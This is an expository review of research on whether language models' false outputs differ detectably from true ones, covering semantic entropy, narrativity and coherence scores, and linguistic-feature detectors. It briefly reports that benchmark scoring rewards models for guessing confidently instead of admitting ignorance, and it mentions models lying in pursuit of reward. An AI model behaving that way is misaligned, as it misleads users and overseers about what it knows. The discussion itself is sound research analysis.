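# Whether false outputs of language models differ systematically from true ones

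## What would count as a difference between false and true outputs

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In a stage called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. They then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of what it writes is true, but some is false, and the false statements usually have the same grammar and assured tone as the true ones.

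In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. No single date looks false by itself, but together they show that at least two must be, since a person has only one birthday. Whether false outputs differ from true ones therefore depends on what one examines. Researchers have examined how story-like a text is, how well its parts fit together, its vocabulary and length, the reasoning that precedes an answer, and how the model responds when asked again.

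### What a false output is

A false output is a statement or answer from a language model that is factually wrong. Much research that seems to be about false outputs measures something else.

Older studies mostly tested whether a text stays faithful to a source. A program's summary of a news article, for example, should contain only information from the article. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a summary can be unfaithful. If the article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the summary contradicts its source. If the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article does not mention China, nobody can confirm or refute the addition from the article, though it may well be true. Many test sets nonetheless mark such a sentence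 as a hallucination, the field's usual word for false or unsupported output. If a study then finds that the marked sentences are longer or livelier than the others, that finding applies to unsupported text and may not apply to false text.

Expressed uncertainty also needs its own category. A model may decline to answer or warn that it is unsure, and many scoring schemes count both as failures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The older model is slightly more accurate by this measure, even though it made almost three times as many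 errors. Counting refusals as errors would also distort comparisons between true and false texts. Two thirds of the newer model's "errors" would contain some version of "I don't know", and a program could pick them out by that phrase without learning anything about false statements.

A lie is a falsehood told on purpose. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) separate out cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, on the grounds that a different mechanism produces them. Falsehoods that a model writes at a researcher's request for a test set should also be kept separate from natural errors, which arise while the model is trying to answer.

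Researchers' use of the word "hallucination" does not follow these distinctions. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, collected 333 records that define "AI hallucination", and found that usage was inconsistent and some definitions contradicted others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four reported having done so in their own work. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how users perceive such errors, relays the philosophical objection that the word is wrong because a model does not misperceive anything and is indifferent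 to truth.

"Confabulation", the usual alternative to "hallucination", also lacks a settled meaning. The term comes from psychiatry, where it means a false account given without intent to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, use it for an impulse to turn limited information into a self-consistent story. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Farquhar's (Yarin Gal of Oxford), use the term for an error that no rephrasing of the question corrects, which excludes the sotorasib case.

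### Where a difference could lie

The first kind of difference would be in the text itself. Length, vocabulary, grammar and hedging are surface features that a reader or a program can identify without checking any facts. Coherence and story-likeness need more interpretation, but they are also properties of a single written answer.

The difference could also lie in how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly, which a single answer cannot show. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in the same group. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how evenly the answers are spread across them. This semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.69 if five mean one thing and five another, and 2.30 if all ten differ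 in meaning.

The third possible difference is inside the model. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it generates text, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these whether the output is false. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe to compare with their own method. It did worse on question sets unlike those it was trained on, so part of what it had learned was specific to the training questions. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

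### How to measure it

One measure of difference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score, such as answer length, is higher for a random false output than for a random true one. Suppose a model gives three true answers, of 4, 6 and 9 words, and two false ones, of 8 and 12 words. The 12-word answer is longer than all three true ones, and the 8-word answer is longer than two of them. The false answer is therefore longer in five of the six possible pairs, which gives length an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 also indicates a difference, but in the opposite direction; here it would mean that false answers tend to be shorter.

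The effect size, or Cohen's d, measures the same kind of gap by dividing the difference between the two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. In the example, the averages are 6.3 and 10 words and the spread is about 2.6, so d is 1.4. That would be a very large effect, but five answers are too few to establish anything. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, those two values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.71, so even with a "large" difference, more than a quarter of the pairs are ranked wrongly.

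Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a difference is large enough to matter. With 10,000 answers in each group, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations (d = 0.05) would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Yet a measure with that difference would correctly rank only 51 in 100 pairs of one true and one false answer.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that a detector labels correctly, can't be interpreted without the base rate, the share of outputs that are false. In the SimpleQA results above, excluding refusals, a detector that calls every answer false is right 76% of the time for o4-mini, because 75 of that model's 99 answers are false, and 54% of the time for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, since giving every answer the same label doesn't rank them. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is better for comparing studies, but it can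 make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and a detector flags 80% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones, it correctly flags 40 answers and wrongly flags 190.

### Three comparisons

A measure of difference also needs two groups of text, and the choice of groups decides much of what a result can mean.

Many studies pool a model's answers to different questions and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. This shows whether a feature would help to flag errors on a similar mix of questions, but not whether the feature is tied to falsity itself. Wrong answers are more common on hard and obscure questions, which may call for a different kind of answer. For example, if the hard questions require explanations and the easy ones require only names, long answers will be wrong more often, even if right and wrong answers to any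 given question are equally long. Semantic entropy allows only this pooled comparison, because it has one value per question, shared by the right and wrong answers the model gives.

A researcher can sample several answers to the same question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. Topic and difficulty are then the same for both groups, so any remaining difference is much better evidence that true and false answers themselves differ. The method needs both right and wrong answers. It works for the sotorasib question, where the model gives both, but not for Kalai's birthday, where all three answers were wrong. It therefore excludes questions the model never answers correctly, which may be the ones it has the least information about.

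The remaining design compares a natural error with a reference answer to the same question that somebody else wrote or edited. Farquhar and colleagues print examples from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. When asked for the function of a protein named STARD10, the model produced a false sentence of 22 words, while the reference answer has six. When asked about a sector of the construction industry, it produced a correct answer of 16 words, against a reference of seven. The model writes longer answers than the people who compile reference lists, and a study that compared only the first pair could mistake this for a difference between false and true answers. Such a design can show how a model's errors differ from a particular standard of good answers, but it reveals little about truth and falsity unless the model's correct answers are also compared with their references.

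### Why errors might carry no mark

There is a good theoretical reason to expect no difference between the text of false and true outputs. Training rewards a model for producing text that resembles its training documents, and further training can remove any regular flaw in its errors. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that earlier models, which predicted each word from the few words before it, often produced plain nonsense. Those models' errors were therefore easier to spot.

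*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes part of this idea exact. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and define a task, Is-It-Valid, of telling the two apart. Half of the test items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. Any pretrained model can serve as a classifier for this task: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

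err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. It measures miscalibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

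The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given low probability to statements that occur in the training text. A calibrated model still assigns about the right total probability to all low-probability statements together. Valid statements can account for only a little of that total, because they are few and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

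To illustrate the formula, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half the test. Since δ is zero, the bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is close to the actual rate of 364/365.

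The same approach gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts such as this one, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar bound for a simpler setting, without questions or refusals. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain that models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because both follow learnable patterns, while one-off details follow none.

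The theorem shows that when a model cannot distinguish valid statements from errors, it must produce errors. It does not show that a model avoids every error it could have recognised, so some false outputs may still differ detectably from true ones. The bound is also limited to well-calibrated pretrained models. The 2025 paper notes that a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never err.

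For finished products, the argument is about incentives. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of success scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined are graded this way. Developers who select models by such scores favour those that guess without saying so, and the text loses the hedges that would most clearly mark an answer as doubtful.

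### Why guessing might leave traces

In the birthday example, a model that spreads its probability over 365 dates gives an unremarkable date each time, but usually a different one. The theory therefore predicts that errors will show up clearly when the question is repeated, even if no single answer looks wrong. Kalai and colleagues used this by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores show that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, because some of the withheld answers were correct.

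Whether a single text can show traces of being false is harder to settle by argument. A date on its own is too short to contain them, but a paragraph is long enough. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams, and observe that bluffs are often overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student might put "sometime in autumn". These traits would distinguish false answers from cautious ones but not from true ones, since someone who knows the date also writes "September 30".

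Sui and colleagues draw on a different human habit. People who lack details often fill the gaps with a coherent story that resembles the truth, without meaning to deceive anyone. If language models have learned this habit from human writing, their false replies should read more like stories than their true ones do.

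## Are false replies more story-like and more coherent? The 2024 dialogue study

In a paper that appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in August 2024, Sui and colleagues tested this prediction on three collections of short conversational replies. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for narrativity, or how story-like it is. Replies labelled as hallucinations had a higher average score than the rest in all three collections. In the abstract, they conclude that hallucinated outputs are both more story-like and more coherent than true ones.

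The difference in narrativity is moderate in two of the collections and close to zero in the third. The difference is also hard to interpret because the labels mark something other than factual error. The evidence on coherence is even weaker, since the paper contains no direct comparison of coherence between false and true replies.

### Three collections of replies

The largest natural collection is *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), which is based on an older set of conversations called Wizard of Wikipedia. In each conversation, one person (the seeker) asks about a topic, and another (the wizard) replies using a short passage from Wikipedia. Dziri's team paid crowdworkers to judge whether the passage supported each of the wizard's replies, and to rewrite the replies it didn't support. Sui and colleagues scored 21,445 of the original replies, which were all written by people,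 so this part of the study contains no language model output.

The second collection, which Sui and colleagues call BEGIN, has 2,397 replies. They attribute it to *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), an audit of whether chatbots pick up unsupported statements from their training data. Two linguists labelled 200 human replies from each of three conversation datasets, plus 200 replies from each of three models (GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL) on each dataset, about 2,400 in total. The models all predate ChatGPT and are far weaker than current systems.

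The third collection is the dialogue part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 true replies and 10,000 false counterparts that ChatGPT wrote on instruction. So none of the three collections contains both a modern chatbot's natural errors and the same chatbot's true answers.

### How the narrativity score works

The score comes from research on Reddit. In *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?*, Antoniak, Mire and colleagues (2023) marked the stories in 502 posts and comments. They defined a story as a sequence of events involving one or more people. Two events are enough if they are meaningfully connected. A text about a person who has ordered an Xbox and bought an adapter for it describes two events but does not count as a story. By this definition, 47% of the texts contained a story.

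Antoniak and colleagues then compared the story passages with the texts without stories. Past-tense verbs (effect size 1.74) and first-person singular pronouns such as "I" and "my" (1.05) were much more common in the story passages. Present- and future-tense verbs and the pronoun "you" were more common in the other texts.

Sui and colleagues used this dataset to train several classifiers to recognise stories. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on the Reddit test texts and did almost as well on a larger collection from other researchers. The team then read the classifiers' results on dialogue and chose the classifier that seemed to work best there. A reply's narrativity score is this classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a story.

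The classifier was trained on texts of 100 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a wizard's reply in FaithDial averages about 20. One or two sentences have little room for a sequence of events. Even so, three quarters of the hallucinated FaithDial replies and more than half of the true ones scored 0.5 or higher, meaning the classifier rated them at least as likely to be stories as not. In the Reddit data, where the texts are at least five times as long, only 34% of comments contained a story.

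These high scores suggest that the classifier responds to features that often accompany stories, such as the word "I", even in replies that tell no story. The scores may still rank the replies in a meaningful way, but a score of 0.62 should not be read as a 62% chance that a reply contains a story.

### The size of the difference

The averages and spreads below are from Sui and colleagues. The effect sizes and AUROCs follow from them.

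| Collection | Hallucinated replies, average (spread) | True replies, average (spread) | Effect size | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 (0.178) | 0.518 (0.186) | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 (0.183) | 0.561 (0.187) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 (0.138) | 0.638 (0.168) | 0.11 | 0.53 |

For FaithDial, the averages differ by 0.102 and the typical spread within the groups is 0.181, which gives an effect size (d) of 0.56. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d/√2. Here d/√2 is 0.40, so the AUROC is 0.65, which means the hallucinated reply is more story-like in about 65 of 100 random pairs.

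An effect of this size is visible in averages but of little use for judging a single reply. A program that flagged every FaithDial reply scoring above 0.64, the median of the hallucinated group, would catch half of that group but also flag more than a quarter of the true replies.

FaithDial and BEGIN also contain partial hallucinations, replies that mix supported and unsupported content. Their narrativity scores average 0.606 in FaithDial and 0.612 in BEGIN, in both cases between the averages for true and fully hallucinated replies. We would expect this ordering if narrativity increased with the amount of unsupported content, so it supports Sui and colleagues' interpretation.

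HaluEval offers much less support. Its false replies score only 0.017 higher on average than its true ones. With 10,000 replies in each group, that difference is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the medians are almost equal, at 0.669 for false replies and 0.664 for true ones, and the order reverses at the top of the scale, where the most story-like quarter starts at 0.759 for false replies and 0.768 for true ones. The false replies have a higher average mainly because fewer of them have very low scores. If a tendency to tell stories caused the errors, we would expect more of the highest scores to belong to false replies.

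The collections also differ from each other as much as true and false replies do. True replies in HaluEval average 0.638, higher than the 0.620 average for hallucinated replies in FaithDial. A cut-off chosen on one collection would therefore work badly on another.

### Predicting the label from the score

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a score into a probability. They counted partial hallucinations as false. If x is a reply's narrativity, the fitted chance that it carries a hallucination label is

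P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631x)).

The coefficient of 0.631 is more than ten times its standard error, so the association is statistically very secure, but it is also very weak. Raising narrativity from 0.50 to 0.65, which is more than the difference between true and false replies in any of the collections, increases the formula's predicted chance of a hallucination label from 66.5% to 68.5%. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest increases it only from 59% to 73%.

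The predicted chance of hallucination never falls below 50%, so the formula labels every reply "hallucinated". Its accuracy is therefore 68.1%, the share of replies that are hallucinated.

The log likelihood, a measure of how well a formula fits the data, supports the same conclusion. It is about −27,454 for a formula without narrativity, which assigns every reply the base rate. Including narrativity raises it to −27,397.6. Measured by this proportional improvement, narrativity explains about 0.2% of the variation in the labels.

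These figures probably understate the association within FaithDial. Sui and colleagues describe the regression as covering FaithDial and BEGIN, but its 43,842 observations equal the total for all three collections, including HaluEval. Because HaluEval shows almost no difference, including it would have lowered the coefficient. The FaithDial averages alone give an estimated coefficient of about 2.8. With that coefficient, the same increase from 0.50 to 0.65 would raise the chance of a hallucination label from about 84% to 89%. This stronger association is still of little use for identifying which replies are hallucinated, because 87% of the FaithDial replies in the study have that label.

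Three quarters of the FaithDial replies that the regression counts as false are only partial hallucinations. Sui and colleagues point out that these are slightly less story-like than full hallucinations, so counting them as false probably weakens the result. Including them also changes what the result means, because a partial hallucination can contain several accurate statements.

### Personal remarks counted as hallucinations

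The labels in FaithDial and BEGIN record whether a passage supports a reply. In their audit, Dziri and colleagues define a hallucination as a reply that cannot be fully verified from the passage, "even if it is true in the real world". They explicitly include personal opinions, experiences and feelings.

In one FaithDial conversation that shows the effect, the seeker says they would love to learn to surf but are afraid of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", and describes how exhilarating it is to ride a wave. The crowdworkers labelled this a partial hallucination because the Wikipedia passage contains nothing about the wizard's hobbies. The reply could still be true, because the person who wrote it may well love surfing.

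In the audit, personal disclosure accounts for 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, and for 56.2% and 61.5% in the other two human datasets. But faithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia almost always convey objective information.

People use the word "I" when they talk about themselves, and in the Reddit data it is one of the stronger signs of a story. Hallucinated replies could therefore have higher narrativity simply because people sound more like storytellers when they chat about their own lives than when they pass on facts from an encyclopedia. That would be a real difference between two kinds of conversation, but it would not show whether false statements read differently from true ones.

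Sui and colleagues also compare hallucinated FaithDial replies with the crowdworkers' corrected versions, and find that the originals tend to be more story-like. This comparison holds the conversation constant, but the corrections also remove personal material. In the corrected version of the surfing example, the wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, then gives a fact about surfers. In the next exchange, the original wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves, while the corrected one discusses standing waves in lakes and rivers. The crowdworkers were following instructions to replace unsupported content with content from the passage, so one would expect narrativity to fall even if every original remark had been true.

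The small difference in HaluEval fits this explanation, because HaluEval's false replies do not depend on a rule that treats personal remarks as hallucinations. But ChatGPT wrote those replies to be plausible and may have made them resemble the true ones in style, which could also explain the small difference. A better test would compare only the replies without personal disclosure. FaithDial's crowdworkers marked such disclosure, so this is possible, but Sui and colleagues report no such analysis.

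### True replies with little content

The set of true replies also has problems. Sui and colleagues count any reply without a hallucination label as true, so the set includes two groups of replies that are poor examples of true answers.

Generic replies convey no factual information. The audit's examples are "Sounds good" and "I'm not sure about that", and the second expresses uncertainty. Uncooperative replies are consistent with the passage but do not fit the conversation. Many copy a long stretch of Wikipedia. Neither kind of reply is likely to resemble a story.

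These replies probably make up a large part of FaithDial's true group. Sui and colleagues used the 21,445 replies that crowdworkers rewrote, and the crowdworkers were instructed to rewrite hallucinated, generic and uncooperative replies. A reply that was both accurate and helpful needed no rewriting, so it would usually be missing from the sample. The percentages that Dziri and colleagues give in the FaithDial paper imply that about 1,950 of the original replies were generic or uncooperative. If the crowdworkers followed the instructions, those replies make up about two thirds of the 2,852 in Sui and colleagues' true group.

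In BEGIN, the true group partly reflects which model wrote the reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of GPT-2's replies contained hallucinations, compared with 36.0% of CTRL's. CTRL was trained to avoid pronouns and stay close to the passage, and as a result 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, most of them copied text. CTRL contributes many dry, impersonal replies to the true group, while GPT-2 contributes many personal ones to the hallucinated group. Some of BEGIN's difference in narrativity may therefore just be a difference in style between the two models. Comparing true and hallucinated replies separately for each model would avoid this problem.

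### Evidence on coherence

To measure coherence, Sui and colleagues used DEAM, a program by Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*. Its developers took human conversations as examples of coherent dialogue and created incoherent versions of them. They first converted each conversation into a diagram of its meaning, with concepts as points and the relations between them as links. They then damaged the diagram in one or more of four ways:

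- adding a statement that contradicts an earlier one;
- changing a pronoun so that it refers to the wrong person or thing;
- replacing a concept with an irrelevant one from elsewhere in the conversation;
- removing questions or details, so that a speaker seems less engaged.

Another program turned the damaged diagrams back into text. The developers then trained a classifier to tell the original conversations from the damaged ones. The coherence score is the classifier's estimate of the chance that a conversation is an original.

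DEAM's scores match people's coherence ratings only to a limited extent. The correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.47 in a set of 125 conversations and 0.19 in a set of 2,200. The earlier programs that Ghazarian and colleagues tested did worse, and several had correlations near zero. DEAM was also built for whole conversations, which average about 22 and 14 turns in its two training sets, so it may be less reliable for judging a single reply.

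DEAM's training data create a further difficulty. One of its two sources of coherent conversations is TopicalChat, where the audit found hallucinations in 63.9% of the human replies it examined. The other is PersonaChat, in which crowdworkers chat in the role of an assigned character. DEAM's examples of coherent dialogue are therefore full of personal remarks and invented detail. It was also trained to treat a lack of detail as incoherence, which should lower the scores of generic replies. Uncooperative replies are incoherent by definition. Sui and colleagues count generic and uncooperative replies as true, so true replies may score lower for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

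Sui and colleagues report a regression of coherence on narrativity, but not the average coherence of false and true replies. The regression has a coefficient of 0.372, an intercept of 0.433 and a pseudo R-squared of 0.004, so narrativity accounts for very little of the variation in coherence. If the regression takes its usual form, predicted coherence rises from 0.650 to 0.663 when narrativity rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The regression has 65,287 observations, 21,445 more than the other regression, so it seems to include the corrected FaithDial replies as well as the originals.

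The claim that false replies are more coherent therefore depends on two others, that false replies are more story-like and that more story-like replies are more coherent. When both associations are weak, the conclusion does not follow. If narrativity were the only link, the difference of 0.10 in FaithDial would make hallucinated replies more coherent by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any other difference between the groups could easily outweigh that, in either direction. But DEAM and the narrativity classifier are both imprecise, which tends to obscure real associations, so a stronger link between falsehood and coherence could exist without showing up in these figures.

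Coherence also varies with who wrote a text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ilinykh and colleagues compared 60 human stories with stories by five recent models, all based on the same sequences of film images. They combined five measures, including whether characters persist through a story and how often the topic changes. The human stories averaged 0.50, and the models ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. These scores are not comparable with DEAM's, and the experiment did not examine truth. But BEGIN mixes human and machine text, so a difference in coherence between human and machine authors could be mistaken for a difference between true and false replies.

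Sui and colleagues call the study a preliminary exploration and do not claim that narrativity causes coherence. They say that firmer conclusions will need better models of narrative and more evaluation by people. Their wider argument, that story-like false replies can be valuable, rests partly on research about how people use stories. They note that the benefits for users of language models still need testing.

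### A clinical distinction applied to a language model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines a model's wrong answers to factual questions. It borrows the distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation from Michael Kopelman's 1987 research on patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. The study describes spontaneous confabulations as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked ones as briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

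The researchers converted this description into three measurements. The first is the model's uncertainty about each token, which they use to indicate how confidently it delivers an answer. The second, an elaboration ratio, is meant to capture how much narrative surrounds the answer. The third is the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual confidence. The researchers use these measurements to sort the outputs into six categories. On 50 examples they labelled by hand, the automatic categories agreed with their labels at a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

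They applied the method to 200 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In one condition the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and in the other it did not. Without reasoning, it declined to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its outputs were confabulations. They classed 29% of all outputs as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones.

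Reasoning therefore made the model more accurate and also far more likely to give a wrong answer. This is weak evidence on whether false answers are more story-like than true ones, because the reported results break down the wrong answers but don't compare how elaborate the wrong and right answers were. A model that reasons at length may include just as much narrative with its correct answers. The sample is also small. If each condition had 100 outputs, the 3% accuracy without reasoning represents three correct answers.

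The two labels also differ from clinical usage. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, confabulations are provoked if they respond to direct questions and spontaneous if they arise without an external stimulus. A trivia question is a direct question, so by this definition all of the model's confabulations were provoked.

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, reject elaborateness as a way to separate the two types and call such criteria arbitrary. In their study of 16 patients with severe amnesia, they classed a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient had acted on a false belief. One man qualified because he asked to use a doctor's telephone to arrange a deer hunt that afternoon, although his stories were not elaborate. A woman who invented bizarre plans for the day did not qualify, because she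 produced them only when questioned and never acted on them. The 2024 dialogue study's "spontaneous" category is therefore better understood as a label for confident, elaborate errors than as the clinical category of the same name.

One of Schnider and colleagues' findings does resemble the model's behaviour. Patients who recalled more words from a list also tended to produce more false ones. The researchers suggest that provoked confabulations are a side effect of searching harder through a damaged memory. The model likewise produced more right answers and more wrong ones with reasoning switched on. This similarity in results does not show that the causes are similar.

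The same research tested the idea that confabulation fills gaps in knowledge, which is central to Sui and colleagues' definition. Schnider and colleagues asked patients about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody could know the answers, so any substantive reply would fill a gap. Patients who confabulated were no more inclined to answer than the others. This small experiment on amnesia does not contradict the studies of healthy people that Sui and colleagues also draw on, but it does show that even in the patients for whom the term was coined, false accounts need not come from a general urge to fill gaps.

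## Do vocabulary, grammar and confident wording give errors away?

Narrativity and coherence scores come from trained classifiers, which make mistakes. Vocabulary, grammar and hedging are easier to measure because a program can count words. An early, seemingly successful attempt to detect GPT-3's false answers from such counts did about as well as always making the same guess. Detection clearly beat guessing in a 2026 study of newer models, though partly because the content of the models' explanations revealed the errors. No research appears to support the popular claim that models sound more certain when they are wrong.

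### A detector with 220 features

People who write fake news or spam sometimes write differently from people who report facts. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) examined whether language models also write differently when their answers are false. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The smallest, Ada, has about 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, Davinci, has about 175 billion.

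Most of the questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. "I don't know" counts as a truthful answer, so the true group includes some expressed uncertainty, and a detector could gain accuracy just by recognising that phrase. Lee and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens. They used another version of GPT-3, trained as a judge, to label the answers true or false, and checked its labels for Davinci's answers by hand.

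A program then computed 220 features of each answer, such as the number of adjectives, the number of named people and places per word, and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The researchers gave these features to a support vector machine, a classifier that represents each answer as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and fits a boundary between true and false answers. They trained it on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

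The detector correctly labelled 75.6% of Davinci's TruthfulQA answers. It also correctly labelled 72.0% of answers to 500 elementary science questions from another dataset, OpenBookQA. Lee and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to detect false answers without checking their content, but warned that their datasets were small.

### What a constant guess would score

Davinci answered 642 of 836 TruthfulQA questions wrongly. A program that called every answer false would therefore be right 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than the detector. The results for the other models are similar.

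| Model | False answers (of 836) | Accuracy of always guessing "false" | Accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 578 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 618 | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| Curie | 639 | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Davinci | 642 | 76.8% | 75.6% |

The detector beats the constant guess only for Curie, by 2.3 percentage points, or about four answers in a test set of roughly 165. With a test set this small, chance alone would often move the accuracy by three points.

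Lee and colleagues also trained detectors on one model's answers and tested them on another's. Accuracy barely fell, which they took as evidence that the models use language in similar ways. But accuracy depended almost entirely on which model's answers were tested. It was between 67.5% and 69.1% for Ada's answers and between 75.6% and 76.5% for Davinci's, whichever models the detectors were trained on. The detectors trained on Curie and on Davinci had identical scores on Ada's answers (67.5%) and on Babbage's (72.8%). We would expect this if both detectors called nearly every answer false, because their accuracy would then be close to the share of false answers in the test.

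### The collapse on a second dataset

The detectors did far worse when tested on a different dataset. One trained on OpenBookQA correctly judged 23.5% of Davinci's TruthfulQA answers, and one trained on TruthfulQA correctly judged 26.1% of the OpenBookQA answers. Lee and colleagues concluded that the linguistic signs of truthfulness can differ greatly between datasets.

A simpler explanation is the difference in base rates. Only about 23% of Davinci's TruthfulQA answers are true, while most of its answers to the elementary science questions seem to have been true. A detector trained on the science questions can do well on them by labeling nearly every answer true, but doing the same on TruthfulQA gives an accuracy of about 23%.

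The numbers fit this explanation closely. Several detectors trained on TruthfulQA answers scored 76.5% on Davinci's answers, and the detector trained on OpenBookQA scored 23.5% on the same answers. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the TruthfulQA detectors called every answer false and the OpenBookQA detector called every answer true. By the same reasoning, the 26.1% implies that about 74% of the OpenBookQA answers were true. Always guessing "true" would then have beaten the detector's 72.0% on that dataset too.

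Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their detector "was often biased towards producing one label" and blame the small amount of data. They tried rescaling the features, dropping some of them and changing the classifier's settings. The best results were 76.2% on TruthfulQA and 74.0% on OpenBookQA, still about the same as always guessing the same label.

### Adjectives and numerals

We can learn little about whether the features contain useful information from a detector that gives almost every answer the same label. The correlations between individual features and truth are more informative, and they are weak.

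In Davinci's TruthfulQA answers, the feature most strongly correlated with truth was a measure of how varied the adjectives are, at 0.114. True answers tended to have slightly more, and more varied, adjectives. If the scores follow bell curves, this correlation corresponds to an effect size of about 0.27 and an AUROC of about 0.58. Even that may overstate the link, since Lee and colleagues picked the strongest of 220 features. If 220 independent features were unrelated to truth, the strongest correlation between any of them and truth in 810 answers would still be about 0.10.

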